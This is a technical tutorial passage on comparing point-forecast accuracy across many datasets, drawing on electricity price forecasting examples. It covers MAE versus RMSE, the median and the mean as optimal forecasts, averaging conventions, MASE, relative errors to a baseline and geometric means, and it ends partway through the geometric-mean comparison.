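# Comparing point-forecast accuracy across many datasets with MAE, RMSE and deviation from the best model

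## What a forecast comparison produces

A point forecast is a single number that predicts a future value, such as the price of electricity between six and seven tomorrow evening. To find out which of several models forecasts most accurately, researchers run them all on historical data, compare each forecast with the actual value, and summarise the errors in a few scores. Many studies do this on more than one dataset, where a dataset is one series, or one group of related series, on which every model gets a score. For example, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks drawn from 96 datasets in seven fields, including energy, retail and health.

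Tomorrow's price could take many values, some more likely than others. A point forecast gives only one statistic of that distribution, usually the mean or the median, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022). Forecasts that give the whole distribution, or several quantiles of it, need different accuracy measures.

### Forecasting one day ahead, many times over

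Electricity markets supply a convenient example. In a day-ahead market, traders bid once a day, usually around noon, and the auction sets 24 prices, one for each hour of the following day. A forecaster therefore has to produce 24 point forecasts before any of the 24 prices exists. (For Europe this is now a simplification. SDAC (2025), the scheme that couples the continent's day-ahead markets, introduced 15-minute trading units for delivery from 1 October 2025, which makes 96 prices a day. Before the change, according to the *SDAC 15 Minute MTU Information Paper*, the standard unit was one hour. Nothing in the reasoning below depends on the difference.)

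The forecast origin is the last data point that a model may use, and the horizon is the distance from the origin to the value it predicts. On the morning of the day-ahead auction, today's prices are already public because yesterday's auction set them, so the origin is the last hour of today. Tomorrow's prices are 1 to 24 steps ahead if steps are counted in hours, and all one step ahead if they are counted in days. Electricity researchers use both ways of counting. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (Ziel and Weron, 2018) compares models of both kinds on 12 datasets.

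The test period is the stretch of data that researchers hold back for scoring. In the simplest design, a fixed-origin evaluation, they fit each model to all the data before the test period and forecast from that one origin. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden change of level may then let a poor model beat a more suitable one. With only one series, a fixed origin also gives just one forecast for each horizon, and Hewamalage and colleagues add that all of these forecasts may fall in an untypical period, such as the Christmas sales.

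In a rolling-origin evaluation, researchers fit a model on past data, forecast the next day, record the errors, then move the origin forward by a day and repeat until the data run out. Ziel and Weron re-estimated every model at each step on a moving window of 730 days and forecast the 24 hours of the following day. This gave 1,459 test days, or about four years, for each of their 11 European datasets.

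Some studies let the window grow instead of sliding it, which suits short series, and some refit a model only occasionally because refitting takes a lot of computing time. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with between 10 and 2,000, and one for larger datasets. The largest datasets therefore have a fixed origin, so variety has to come from the number of series rather than the number of dates.

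In any design, a model may use at each origin only what a forecaster would have known at that moment. This rule is easy to break without noticing. For example, Hewamalage and colleagues describe how smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it leaks information from the test period into the training data.

### The table of errors

Once the actual price is known, each forecast has one forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast. Some texts, such as the textbook chapter *Error measures*, subtract the actual value from the forecast instead. The choice rarely matters for accuracy. In the chapter's example, demand turns out to be 8, so a forecast of 10 and a forecast of 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The sign does matter for bias, which is a model's tendency to forecast too high or too low.

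The full output of a comparison is a table of these errors, with one row for every combination of model, dataset, day and hour. In symbols, $e_{i,j,d,h}$ is the error of model $i$ on dataset $j$ for hour $h$ of day $d$. A few rows of such a table might look like this, with invented prices in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Model | Dataset | Day | Hour | Actual price | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
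| A | 1 | 1 | 17 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 18 | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 19 | 74 | 64 | 10 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 20 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 21 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 17 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |

Real tables are long. In Ziel and Weron's electricity study, each model has 35,016 errors on each of the eleven European datasets, one for every hour of 1,459 test days. The twelfth dataset, from a forecasting competition, has 352 test days and adds 8,448 errors per model. With 58 models, the complete table has about 22.8 million rows.

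The table already reflects decisions about how to handle irregular days and failed models. The change to and from summer time gives one day in March 23 hours and one in October 25. Ziel and Weron made every European day 24 hours long by interpolating the missing hour and averaging the doubled one. When a model crashes or runs out of time, Shchur and colleagues enter the error of their baseline, a fixed simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. This choice is a judgement about how heavily to penalise failure, since a model that fails often will look about as good as the baseline on those tasks.

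### From the table to a score

Two popular summaries are the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For $n$ errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

Model A's five errors in the table are −1, 2, 10, 4 and −2. Without their signs they add up to 19, so the MAE is 19/5 = 3.8. Their squares are 1, 4, 100, 16 and 4, which add up to 125. The average square is 25 and the RMSE is 5. Both results are in euros per megawatt-hour, like the prices. The RMSE is the larger of the two because squaring gives the one bad miss at hour 19 four-fifths of the total, whereas it makes up a little over half of the sum of absolute errors. (A plain average of the five errors, signs included,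 is 2.6. It shows that the model forecast too low over these hours, and it would be zero for a model whose large misses happened to cancel.)

Choosing between MAE and RMSE means choosing a loss, the penalty for an error of a given size. Scoring models over many datasets involves further choices, and two studies with identical tables of results can publish different rankings if they make those choices differently.

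The scale of the errors differs between datasets. The best models that Ziel and Weron tested have an MAE of about 1.7 euros per megawatt-hour on the Nordic system price and about 6 on the Spanish price. In an average of the raw figures, a ten percent improvement on the Spanish series therefore counts for more than three times as much as a ten percent improvement on the Nordic series. Dividing each error by a measure of the dataset's difficulty removes this imbalance, but the analyst then has to choose that measure.

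The method of averaging errors often weights the datasets implicitly. If a researcher pools all of one model's errors from the 12 electricity datasets and averages them, the competition dataset gets about 2 percent of the weight, because its short test period supplies only about 2 percent of the errors. If the researcher averages within each dataset and then across datasets, its weight rises to one-twelfth, or about 8 percent. Both methods are acceptable, but they measure slightly different things, since pooling weights every hour equally and averaging in two stages weights every market equally.

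The order of averaging can change the overall RMSE even when all the groups have the same size. If a model has an RMSE of 3 on one day and 5 on the next, the average of the two is 4, but the RMSE over both days together is the square root of (9 + 25)/2, or about 4.12. The order doesn't affect MAE, because the average of equal-sized groups' averages is the overall average. Medians and geometric means can also be used to summarize results. Hewamalage and colleagues note that they are less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a few outlying series, which makes the arithmetic mean better at revealing that such series exist.

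*fev-bench* first averages each model's errors over all the origins of a task. This produces a matrix with one row per task and one column per model, from which it computes the overall scores. The procedure is sensible for 100 tasks, but the matrix does not show whether one model did better than another in winter or at longer horizons.

### Average and uniform superiority

If model A has a lower overall MAE than model B, then A was more accurate on average over the test period, under the weights used in that average. The overall MAE can't show whether the difference is more than luck, or whether A is the better choice on every dataset and at every hour, because averaging discards the information needed to check either.

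To judge how much of the gap between the two models is due to luck, we need to know how much it varies from day to day and from dataset to dataset. A gap of 0.2 is good evidence of a real difference if it appears nearly every day, but not if it comes from one unusual week. Shchur and colleagues complain that most studies still report single-number summaries, and warn that small gains may vanish or reverse when the mix of datasets in a benchmark changes slightly.

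A model can be the most accurate overall without being the most accurate everywhere, and more data will not change that. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) compared 24 forecasting methods in *ModelRadar* and found that NHITS, a neural network, was the most accurate overall. But it beat the classical methods only on forecasts more than one step ahead, and some classical methods handled anomalies in the data better. Ziel and Weron likewise report that one family of models has a small overall advantage that does not hold across all datasets, seasons and hours.

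Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, distinguishes uniform superiority from average superiority. The paper compares forecasts at several horizons, but its definitions also apply when the errors are divided into other cells, such as one dataset in one season at one hour of the day. A model has uniform superiority over another if its expected loss is lower in every cell. It has average superiority if its expected loss is lower when averaged across all cells, so better performance in some cells can offset worse performance in others. Uniform superiority implies average superiority, but not the reverse.

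A small invented example has two models and three datasets, with the MAE on each:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Model B | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

If these figures were the true long-run losses, model A would have average superiority, by 0.2, under equal weights. It would not have uniform superiority, because B is better by 0.6 on dataset 3. A company that must install one model everywhere and cares equally about the three datasets should choose A. A trader who deals only in the market covered by dataset 3 should choose B, regardless of the average.

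The example also shows how much the average depends on its weights. If dataset 3 gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, both models score 5.55, and any more weight on dataset 3 makes B the better model. Quaedvlieg points out that average superiority requires the user to decide how much a loss in one place matters against a gain in another. Uniform superiority does not require this decision, because if A had the lower loss on all three datasets, it would win under any weights. Conversely, a model that wins under every possible weighting must have the lower loss on every dataset, since all the weight could be put on any one of them.

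Real studies have losses from only one test period, not the long-run losses, so chance affects which model wins each cell. With many cells, the worse model will probably win a few by chance. Quaedvlieg observes that even the model that correctly describes the data is likely to lose to a wrong one at some horizon. Losing a single cell is therefore weak evidence against uniform superiority. Winning every cell can also be weak evidence of uniform superiority. If two models are equally good and the three datasets are independent, one of the models will still win all three a quarter of the time. Formal tests of either kind of superiority have to allow for this chance variation.

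## What MAE and RMSE reward on a single dataset

Even on one dataset, with no weights to argue about, MAE and RMSE can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose that the price for one hour tomorrow will be 30 euros with probability 0.9 and 130 euros with probability 0.1, perhaps because a large power station may fail. Two forecasters both know these odds. One forecasts 30 and the other 40. Over many such hours, their results would be:

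| Forecast | Error when the price is 30 | Error when the price is 130 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 40 | −10 | 90 | 18 | 30.0 |

For the forecast of 40, the MAE is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18, and the RMSE is √(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 8,100) = √900 = 30. Forecasting 30 is far better by MAE, but forecasting 40 is slightly better by RMSE, even though the price is never 40. The two forecasters have the same knowledge of the market and only summarise it differently.

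### The median and the mean

In this example, the median of the possible prices is 30 and the mean is 40. The median always minimizes expected absolute error, and the mean expected squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) develops the general theory, but both results have short proofs.

Let $Y$ be the unknown price and $x$ the forecast. Raising $x$ by one cent increases the absolute error by a cent if $Y \le x$ and reduces it by a cent if $Y > x$. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the price is more likely to be above $x$ than not, and increases it once the price is more likely to be at or below $x$. The expected error is lowest where the two probabilities balance, which is the median. In the example, each euro added to a forecast of 30 increases the error by one euro in nine cases out of ten and reduces it by one euro in the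 tenth, so the MAE rises by 0.8. Adding ten euros raises the MAE from 10 to 18.

For squared error, the expected loss splits into two terms:

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the price, which no forecast can change. The second is zero when the forecast equals the mean. In the example the variance is 900, and forecasting 30 instead of 40 adds 10² = 100. Taking the square root does not change which forecast is best, so the mean also minimises RMSE.

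If the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically, the mean and the median coincide, so the same forecast is best under both MAE and RMSE. Many series are asymmetric. Electricity prices, for example, are moderate most of the time and occasionally very high. If a slow-moving product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero. Always forecasting zero then gives the lowest possible expected MAE, provided nothing known in advance distinguishes one day from another.

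A simulation by Gneiting shows how misleading such scores can be. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, with a strongly skewed distribution, and scored three imaginary forecasters. The statistician knows the process behind the data and forecasts the true mean each day. The optimist and the pessimist ignore the data and always forecast 5 and 0.05, respectively. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest MAE, at 0.96 compared with the statistician's 0.97.

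With the same knowledge, the statistician lowers the MAE to 0.86 by forecasting the median instead of the mean. In this simulation, the median is 0.455 times the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean, and then score the forecast with a measure that suits that statistic.

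### Training on one loss and scoring on another

Researchers fit most forecasting models by minimising a loss on past data, so the same results apply to training. Ordinary least squares minimises squared errors, so its forecasts estimate the mean. A neural network that minimises absolute errors estimates the median. If a study scores both on MAE, the network has an advantage unrelated to how well it captures the market. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly come across papers in which researchers train only their own method on absolute errors, train every competitor on squared errors, and compare them all on MAE.

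The same problem can arise without a selective choice, because developers have different habits. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live benchmark in which models forecast the next day's electricity price, wind power, solar power and demand in six European market zones. Most of the large pretrained models report the median of their predicted distribution. The linear regressions and the models built with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, minimise squared error and so report a mean. The main standings use MAE and therefore favour the median, as the paper notes.

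In the results of the first 32 days, two models adjacent in the ranking swap order between MAE and RMSE, as the theory predicts. Both use weather forecasts, and the benchmark expresses their errors as fractions of a simple baseline's. The pretrained model t0-alpha, which reports a median, has a lower MAE than a LightGBM model (0.334 against 0.337) but a higher RMSE (0.359 against 0.355). Differences this small could easily be chance. The reversal is larger between TiRex, another pretrained model that reports a median, and a linear regression on past values. TiRex has the lower MAE (0.600 against 0.612) but the higher RMSE (0.630 against 0.608). However, the regression took part in about a fifth fewer of the daily comparisons, so the two were not tested under quite the same conditions.

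The training loss alone may not be enough to determine which statistic a model estimates. In *Loss functions in regression models*, Serafin and Weron (2025) apply a transformation that pulls extreme prices towards the centre, fit their models to the transformed prices and convert the forecasts back to euros. The average of the transformed prices does not convert back to the average price, so a model fitted by least squares to the transformed prices no longer estimates exactly the mean in euros.

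Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues summarise Kolassa (2020), *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, as arguing that it makes little sense to train on squared errors if MAE is the final measure, and that a study reporting several measures needs a separate forecast for each. By contrast, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, ran a large empirical comparison and found only small discrepancies between the rankings that different measures produced. They also found that a mismatch between the training loss and the final measure had an insignificant effect on accuracy.

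These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kolassa considers the best forecast for a given distribution, and the 30-or-130 example shows that choosing between the mean and the median can change the MAE by 80 percent. Koutsandreas and colleagues compared average ranks over many series, where differences in quality between methods are probably larger than the typical distance between a mean and a median. A mismatch between forecast and metric is therefore unlikely to make a poor model look excellent, but it can determine which of two models ranks higher when their scores are within a percent or two of each other, as they are in many published comparisons. If a model predicts a whole distribution, researchers can easily avoid the mismatch by using the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE.

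### A few large errors

RMSE can rise while MAE falls, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. If a model makes ten errors of 2, its MAE and RMSE are both 2. If it instead makes nine errors of 1 and one of 8, its MAE falls to 1.7 but its RMSE rises to 2.7.

An exact relation connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{MAE}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(|e|),$$

where the last term is the variance of the absolute errors. For the second set of errors this gives 7.3 = 2.89 + 4.41. The RMSE can therefore never be below the MAE, and the gap between them shows how uneven the sizes of the errors are.

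Whether the extra weight on large errors is desirable depends on how much harm they do. Under squared loss, one miss of 100 euros counts as much as a hundred misses of 10 euros, while under absolute loss it counts as much as ten such misses. A small electricity retailer that can absorb many minor losses, but might not survive a very large one, has good reason to prefer RMSE.

Another argument for RMSE is that means add up and medians generally do not. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasts for totals and their parts, gives the example of two independent quantities, each with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.678. The mean of their sum is 4, but the median of their sum is about 3.672, while the two medians add up to only 3.356. A company that forecasts each shop's sales and the regional total usually wants the shop forecasts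 to add up to the regional one, and forecasts that are optimal under MAE usually do not. For electricity, *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) chooses RMSE as its core measure because market participants usually care about the expected price.

The main objection to RMSE is that a few hours can decide the result. On 2 July 2023, a Sunday with low demand and plentiful renewable power, the German day-ahead price fell to −500 euros per megawatt-hour at three in the afternoon. A model that forecast zero for that hour would have had a squared error of 250,000. A model that misses by 5 euros every hour would need 10,000 hours, more than a year, to accumulate as much squared error, but only 100 hours to accumulate as much absolute error. An RMSE ranking may therefore depend on which model came closest on one unusual afternoon, and may be a poor guide to the following year.

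Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, object to RMSE for a different reason. They argue that costs and profits in most electricity trading depend linearly on prices and on forecasting errors, so squared errors misrepresent what users lose. This is right for costs that rise in proportion to the size of the error, in either direction, which MAE measures exactly. But when a cost rises in proportion to the price, the expected cost depends on the expected price. A factory that must buy one megawatt-hour in the hour when the price is either 30 or 130 euros should budget the expected price of 40 euros, which is also the forecast that minimises RMSE.

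Some users need neither the median nor the mean. A shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from leftover stock should order more than the median demand. Its best forecast is a higher quantile of the demand distribution. The two costs determine which quantile, and neither MAE nor RMSE will identify it.

Custom also influences the choice. Gneiting counted the measures used in several journals in 2008 and found squared error in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review*, and absolute error in eight. He also cites a survey of businesses, published in 2007, in which 36 percent of respondents used absolute error and 9 percent used squared error.

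### What both measures leave out

MAE and RMSE both discard the sign of each error. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error, which is the bias, plus the variance of the errors. For model A in the earlier table of five evening hours, the average error was 2.6 and the mean squared error 25. The bias accounts for 2.6² = 6.76 of the 25, or about 27 percent, but this can't be worked out from the RMSE of 5 alone. MAE has no such simple split. Genov and colleagues publish the bias separately because neither measure separates a constant offset from random error.

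MAE and RMSE also don't depend on when errors occur. Twenty-four errors of 10 euros have the same effect on both scores whether they are spread over a month or all fall on the same day, and whether they occur at night or in the evening peak. A trader with limited cash may be able to cope with the errors if they are spread out, but not if they all fall on one day.

MAE and RMSE also don't measure what an error costs the user, and for some users that cost is only weakly related to either measure. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, study a battery owner who buys power in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one. The owner needs to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive, so a forecast that is 9 euros too high in every hour would serve as well as a perfect one. The paper compares two forecasts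 that each have an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9. Trading on the first earns 24.68 euros, and trading on the second earns 0.16. The first forecast's errors all have the same sign, so it follows the shape of the day's prices much more closely.

They then compared 192 forecasts of German prices by accuracy and by the profit that a battery would have made from 2020 to 2024. For a battery that charges in one hour, the average rank correlation between RMSE and profit was −0.17, and MAE did no better. (A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy and profit ranked the forecasts in the same order.) For a battery that takes three hours, the figures were −0.35 and −0.37. The correlation between forecast and actual prices within each day was a much better guide to profit, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 for the two batteries. All 192 forecasts came from variants of three standard model types,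 so the weak results apply to choosing between fairly similar forecasts and do not imply that a very inaccurate model would be equally profitable.

In another trading study, *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), a model called ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and dataset but did not lead on any of the economic measures. Serafin and Weron trained the same regressions on squared and on absolute errors and used the forecasts to trade with a battery in Germany. Training on squared errors was more profitable in 2021 and 2022, and training on absolute errors was more profitable in 2023 and 2024, so the better choice changed with conditions even for one user in one market. Their most consistent results came from a quantile loss set to give cautious, low forecasts and from a loss of their own design that adds a heavy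 penalty when a model gets the sign of a price difference wrong.

### Averaging before or after the square root

The RMSE over a whole period can differ from the average of the daily RMSEs, as the earlier two-day example showed. The gap widens when the errors vary greatly from day to day. If a model's mean squared error is 1 on Monday and 49 on Tuesday, the daily RMSEs are 1 and 7, which average 4, but the RMSE over both days is 5. Papers use the name RMSE for both measures.

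If every day has the same number of forecasts, the pooled RMSE is at least as large as the average daily RMSE. Its square equals the square of the average daily RMSE plus the variance of the daily RMSEs, in this case 25 = 16 + 9. Averaging daily RMSEs therefore penalizes a bad day less than pooling does. If the data were divided further, until each group held a single forecast, each group's RMSE would be an absolute error and their average would be the MAE. The average daily RMSE thus lies between the MAE and the pooled RMSE.

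The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. A second model with a mean squared error of 20.25 on both days has an RMSE of 4.5 under either method. It ranks ahead of the first model on pooled RMSE (4.5 versus 5) but behind it on average daily RMSE (4.5 versus 4).

Weather forecasters have used both conventions. The first WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather models that learn from data, computed an RMSE for each forecast and averaged the results over time. In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp and colleagues (2023) moved the average over time inside the square root, following the World Meteorological Organization's definition, and found that the two versions differed by less than 2 percent on average. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) also averages inside the square root, while *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather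 Foundation Models* (2025) still averages the RMSEs of individual forecasts.

The difference is probably so small because each of these RMSEs covers a grid of points around the globe, so a storm in one place has little effect on the total. By the formula above, a gap of 2 percent means that the standard deviation of the individual RMSEs is about a fifth of their average. A daily RMSE for electricity prices uses only 24 values from one market and can vary far more, so the gap there could be much larger. Electricity studies mostly pool the errors from all days. Lago and colleagues average the squared errors over all days and hours before taking the root, and *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* squares its daily RMSEs before averaging them, which is equivalent.

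### When the two rankings agree

A model with both a lower MAE and a lower RMSE than another also has a lower average loss under any fixed mixture of absolute and squared error, but not necessarily under other losses. For example, a model with four errors of 4 euros has an MAE and an RMSE of 4, while a model with errors of 0, 0, 0 and 17 euros has an MAE of 4.25 and an RMSE of 8.5. A user who needs forecasts within one euro of the price should still prefer the second model, because it achieves this three times out of four and the first never does.

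The two results are also not independent evidence, because they come from the same errors. One lucky week can lower a model's MAE and RMSE together, so two averages that agree have the same limits as a single average.

MAE and RMSE often rank models in the same order when the models differ greatly in accuracy. In the *EnergyBench* standings, every model that uses weather forecasts ranks ahead of every model that relies on past values alone, on both measures. The reversals occur between models with similar scores.

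When the rankings disagree, the model with the lower MAE must have errors that vary more in size. It may be prone to large misses, or it may forecast the median while the other model forecasts the mean. The average signed error offers a clue, because a good median forecast of a price with occasional upward spikes is too low on average, just as the forecast of 30 was too low by 10 euros. Retraining both models on the same loss is a more direct check. If the disagreement disappears, the difference in training loss was probably the cause.

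## Putting datasets of different scale on one footing

A comparison on many datasets produces one MAE for each model on each dataset, and the simplest overall score is the average of a model's MAEs. This works when all the datasets share a unit and have errors of similar size. Otherwise the result can depend on something as irrelevant as the choice between megawatts and gigawatts. Suppose a model forecasts three series, with these invented results:

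| Series | Model's MAE | Average value of the series | Naive forecast's MAE on past data | Baseline's MAE on the test days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (MW) | 200 | 10,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Wind power (MW) | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Price (€/MWh) | 10 | 80 | 8 | 20 |

The last three columns hold figures that researchers commonly divide the MAE by. (A naive forecast just repeats an earlier value.)

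The plain average of the three MAEs is 170, which has no unit, and the price contributes 2 percent of it. If demand and wind are measured in gigawatts instead of megawatts, the MAEs become 0.2, 0.3 and 10, and the price contributes 95 percent. A second model with price errors 20 percent smaller and demand errors 2 percent larger would do slightly worse in megawatts, with a total MAE of 512 against 510, but much better in gigawatts, with 8.5 against 10.5.

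A shared unit removes this absurdity but not the uneven weights. If $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the MAEs of two models on dataset $j$, then

$$\frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j B_j} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{A_j}{B_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{B_j}{\sum_k B_k}.$$

Comparing two plain averages therefore amounts to averaging the ratios $A_j/B_j$ with weights proportional to model B's errors. The datasets with the largest errors dominate the result, so a model that does well on all the others can still come last.

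Users sometimes want the largest series to dominate the average error. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that these may be the series a business cares about, and that a retailer may be more interested in errors in dollars than in units sold. They recommend plain MAE or RMSE when the series have no real differences in scale. Prices, megawatts and hospital admissions have no common unit, so adding up their errors does not give a meaningful total.

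The usual remedy is to divide each MAE by some scale $s_j$ before averaging:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_j}{s_j}.$$

$s_j$ is the same for every model on a given dataset, so it can't change which model is best there. It only changes how much the dataset counts in the average.

### Dividing by the average value

The most familiar way to scale an error is to divide it by the average value of the series, which gives a percentage of the typical level. In the example, the scaled errors are 2 percent for demand, 30 percent for wind and 12.5 percent for the price. This removes the units, but wind now makes up two-thirds of the total and demand less than a twentieth. Wind power is hard to forecast relative to its level, and dividing by the average does not adjust for that difficulty.

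Dividing an error by the average of the data requires a scale with a meaningful zero. An error of 2 degrees is 20 percent of an average temperature of 10 °C, but less than 1 percent of the same temperature in kelvin. Electricity prices have a meaningful zero but can fall below it, so a market with many negative prices may have an average close to zero and therefore a very large scaled error. Averaging the absolute values of the prices helps. The scaled error can also be very large for a product that sells one unit every hundred days, because its average daily sales are only 0.01.

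A trend also distorts errors scaled by an average. If a company's sales have doubled since the period used to compute the average, the scaled errors are twice as large as they would be relative to today's sales. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same effect after a sudden change of level. Computing the average over the test period avoids the outdated level, but if there is a trend or break within that period, a single average still represents several different levels.

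An older alternative, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), divides each absolute error by the actual value at that moment and averages the resulting percentages. It can't be computed when an actual value is zero, and it can change which forecast is best even on a single series. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) gives an example from Kolassa and Schutz with values spread evenly between 10 and 50. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE because errors on small values count for more. Dividing every error in a series by the same average avoids this side effect.

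### MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a scale that reflects how much a series moves rather than how high it is. They divide by the average error that a naive forecast would have made on the training data. The result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

$$\mathrm{MASE}_j = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_j}{\dfrac{1}{T-s}\displaystyle\sum_{t=s+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-s}|}.$$

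Here $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the training data, and the naive forecast of each value is the value $s$ steps earlier. The original version uses $s = 1$, the previous value. Shchur and colleagues set $s$ to the length of one season, for example $s = 12$ for monthly data.

Hyndman and Koehler argued mainly that the other measures in use break down on ordinary data. They tried four simple forecasting methods on three real series: one from a large forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant. The series contained zeros, negative values or the same value twice in a row, which made many of the measures infinite or undefined. Only MASE was usable on all three. Its denominator is zero only if the training data never change from one step (or season) to the next.

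Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE fits the standard Diebold-Mariano test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, whereas various other criteria lack the statistical properties the test relies on.

A MASE of 2 means that the errors are on average twice as large as those of the naive forecast on the training data. It doesn't show how the naive forecast would have done on the test days. In the example, the model halved the naive forecast's error on the test prices, but its MASE is still 10/8 = 1.25 because prices were more volatile in the test period than before. The naive forecast would have scored 20/8 = 2.5. The three MASEs are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.25, and the price now supplies more than half of the total.

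MASE therefore gives most weight to datasets that were calm in the past and turbulent in the test period. Several other conditions also inflate or deflate the denominator:

- **Intermittent demand.** If a product sold one unit on each of two separate days out of 200, the previous-day forecast had an average error of about 0.02. A model that always forecasts zero, tested in a period with a sale every ten days, has an MAE of 0.1 and a MASE of about 5. Shchur and colleagues checked that no series in their benchmark had this problem.
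- **Short series.** A naive forecast can easily have a very small average error over a handful of observations, as Davydenko and Fildes note.
- **Long horizons.** Forecasting one step ahead is usually easier than forecasting 24, so a good long-range forecast may have a MASE well above 1. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this also makes scores from datasets with different horizons incomparable. Computing the naive errors at the model's own horizon solves the problem, at some cost in simplicity.
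- **Series that swing up and down.** If high values tend to follow low ones, repeating the last value is a terrible forecast. The denominator is then large and the dataset counts for little.

A steady trend does little harm, because the denominator depends on the steps between values and not on their level.

### Dividing by the baseline's error on the test days

A baseline scored on the test days faces the same conditions as the model. Dividing by its error gives the relative error,

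$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_j}{\mathrm{MAE}_{b,j}},$$

where $b$ is the baseline. A value below 1 means that the model beat the baseline. In the example the relative error is 0.5 on all three series, so they count equally. (Other studies divide by the lowest error that any compared model reached.)

A dataset's share of the average is proportional to its relative error, so the datasets on which a model improves least on the baseline count most. In *EnergyBench*, the live benchmark of European electricity forecasts, the baseline is the value at the same time one week earlier, which predicts demand reasonably well but wind poorly. The leading entry, a median of several models that use weather forecasts, has a relative error of 0.130 on wind and 0.546 on demand. In an arithmetic average, reducing its demand error by 10 percent would improve its score more than four times as much as the same reduction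 in its wind error. Genov and colleagues therefore describe the baseline as a common unit of comparison, not a measure of how hard a series is to forecast.

A very accurate baseline causes the opposite distortion. If last week's value is almost right throughout a short test period, every model gets a large relative error on that dataset, which then dominates the average. If a product has no sales in the test period or in the weeks before it, the baseline's error is zero and the ratio is undefined. On a series with a strong trend, by contrast, the error of a baseline that repeats an old value grows at every step, so even a mediocre model looks excellent.

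The ratio also needs several forecasts per dataset. With only one, it is a single error divided by another, and the smaller error may be close to zero by chance. Hyndman and Koehler point out that such a ratio has an undefined mean and infinite variance, so averaging more of them does not give a stable figure.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose a model halves the baseline's error on one dataset and doubles it on another. Its error ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model appears to be 25 percent worse than the baseline. If the model and the baseline swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. Their mean is still 1.25, so the old baseline now appears to be 25 percent worse than the model, which contradicts the first result.

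The arithmetic mean of relative errors is biased in favour of the baseline because a relative error can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. Starting from a relative error of 1, doubling the model's error adds 1, but halving it subtracts only 0.5. Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE has the same bias when averaged over many series, because the average is then an arithmetic mean of ratios weighted by the number of forecasts in each series.

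The geometric mean, the $m$-th root of the product of $m$ ratios, doesn't have this problem. For 0.5 and 2 it is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for comparing computer speeds, where engineers also divide each machine's results by those of a reference machine. Their argument also applies to forecasting.

Let $E_{ij}$ be the error of model $i$ on dataset $j$, and $E_{bj}$ the baseline's error. The geometric mean of the relative errors is

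$$G_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}}{E_{bj}}\right)^{1/m}.$$

To compare model $i$ with model $k$, divide one geometric mean by the other:

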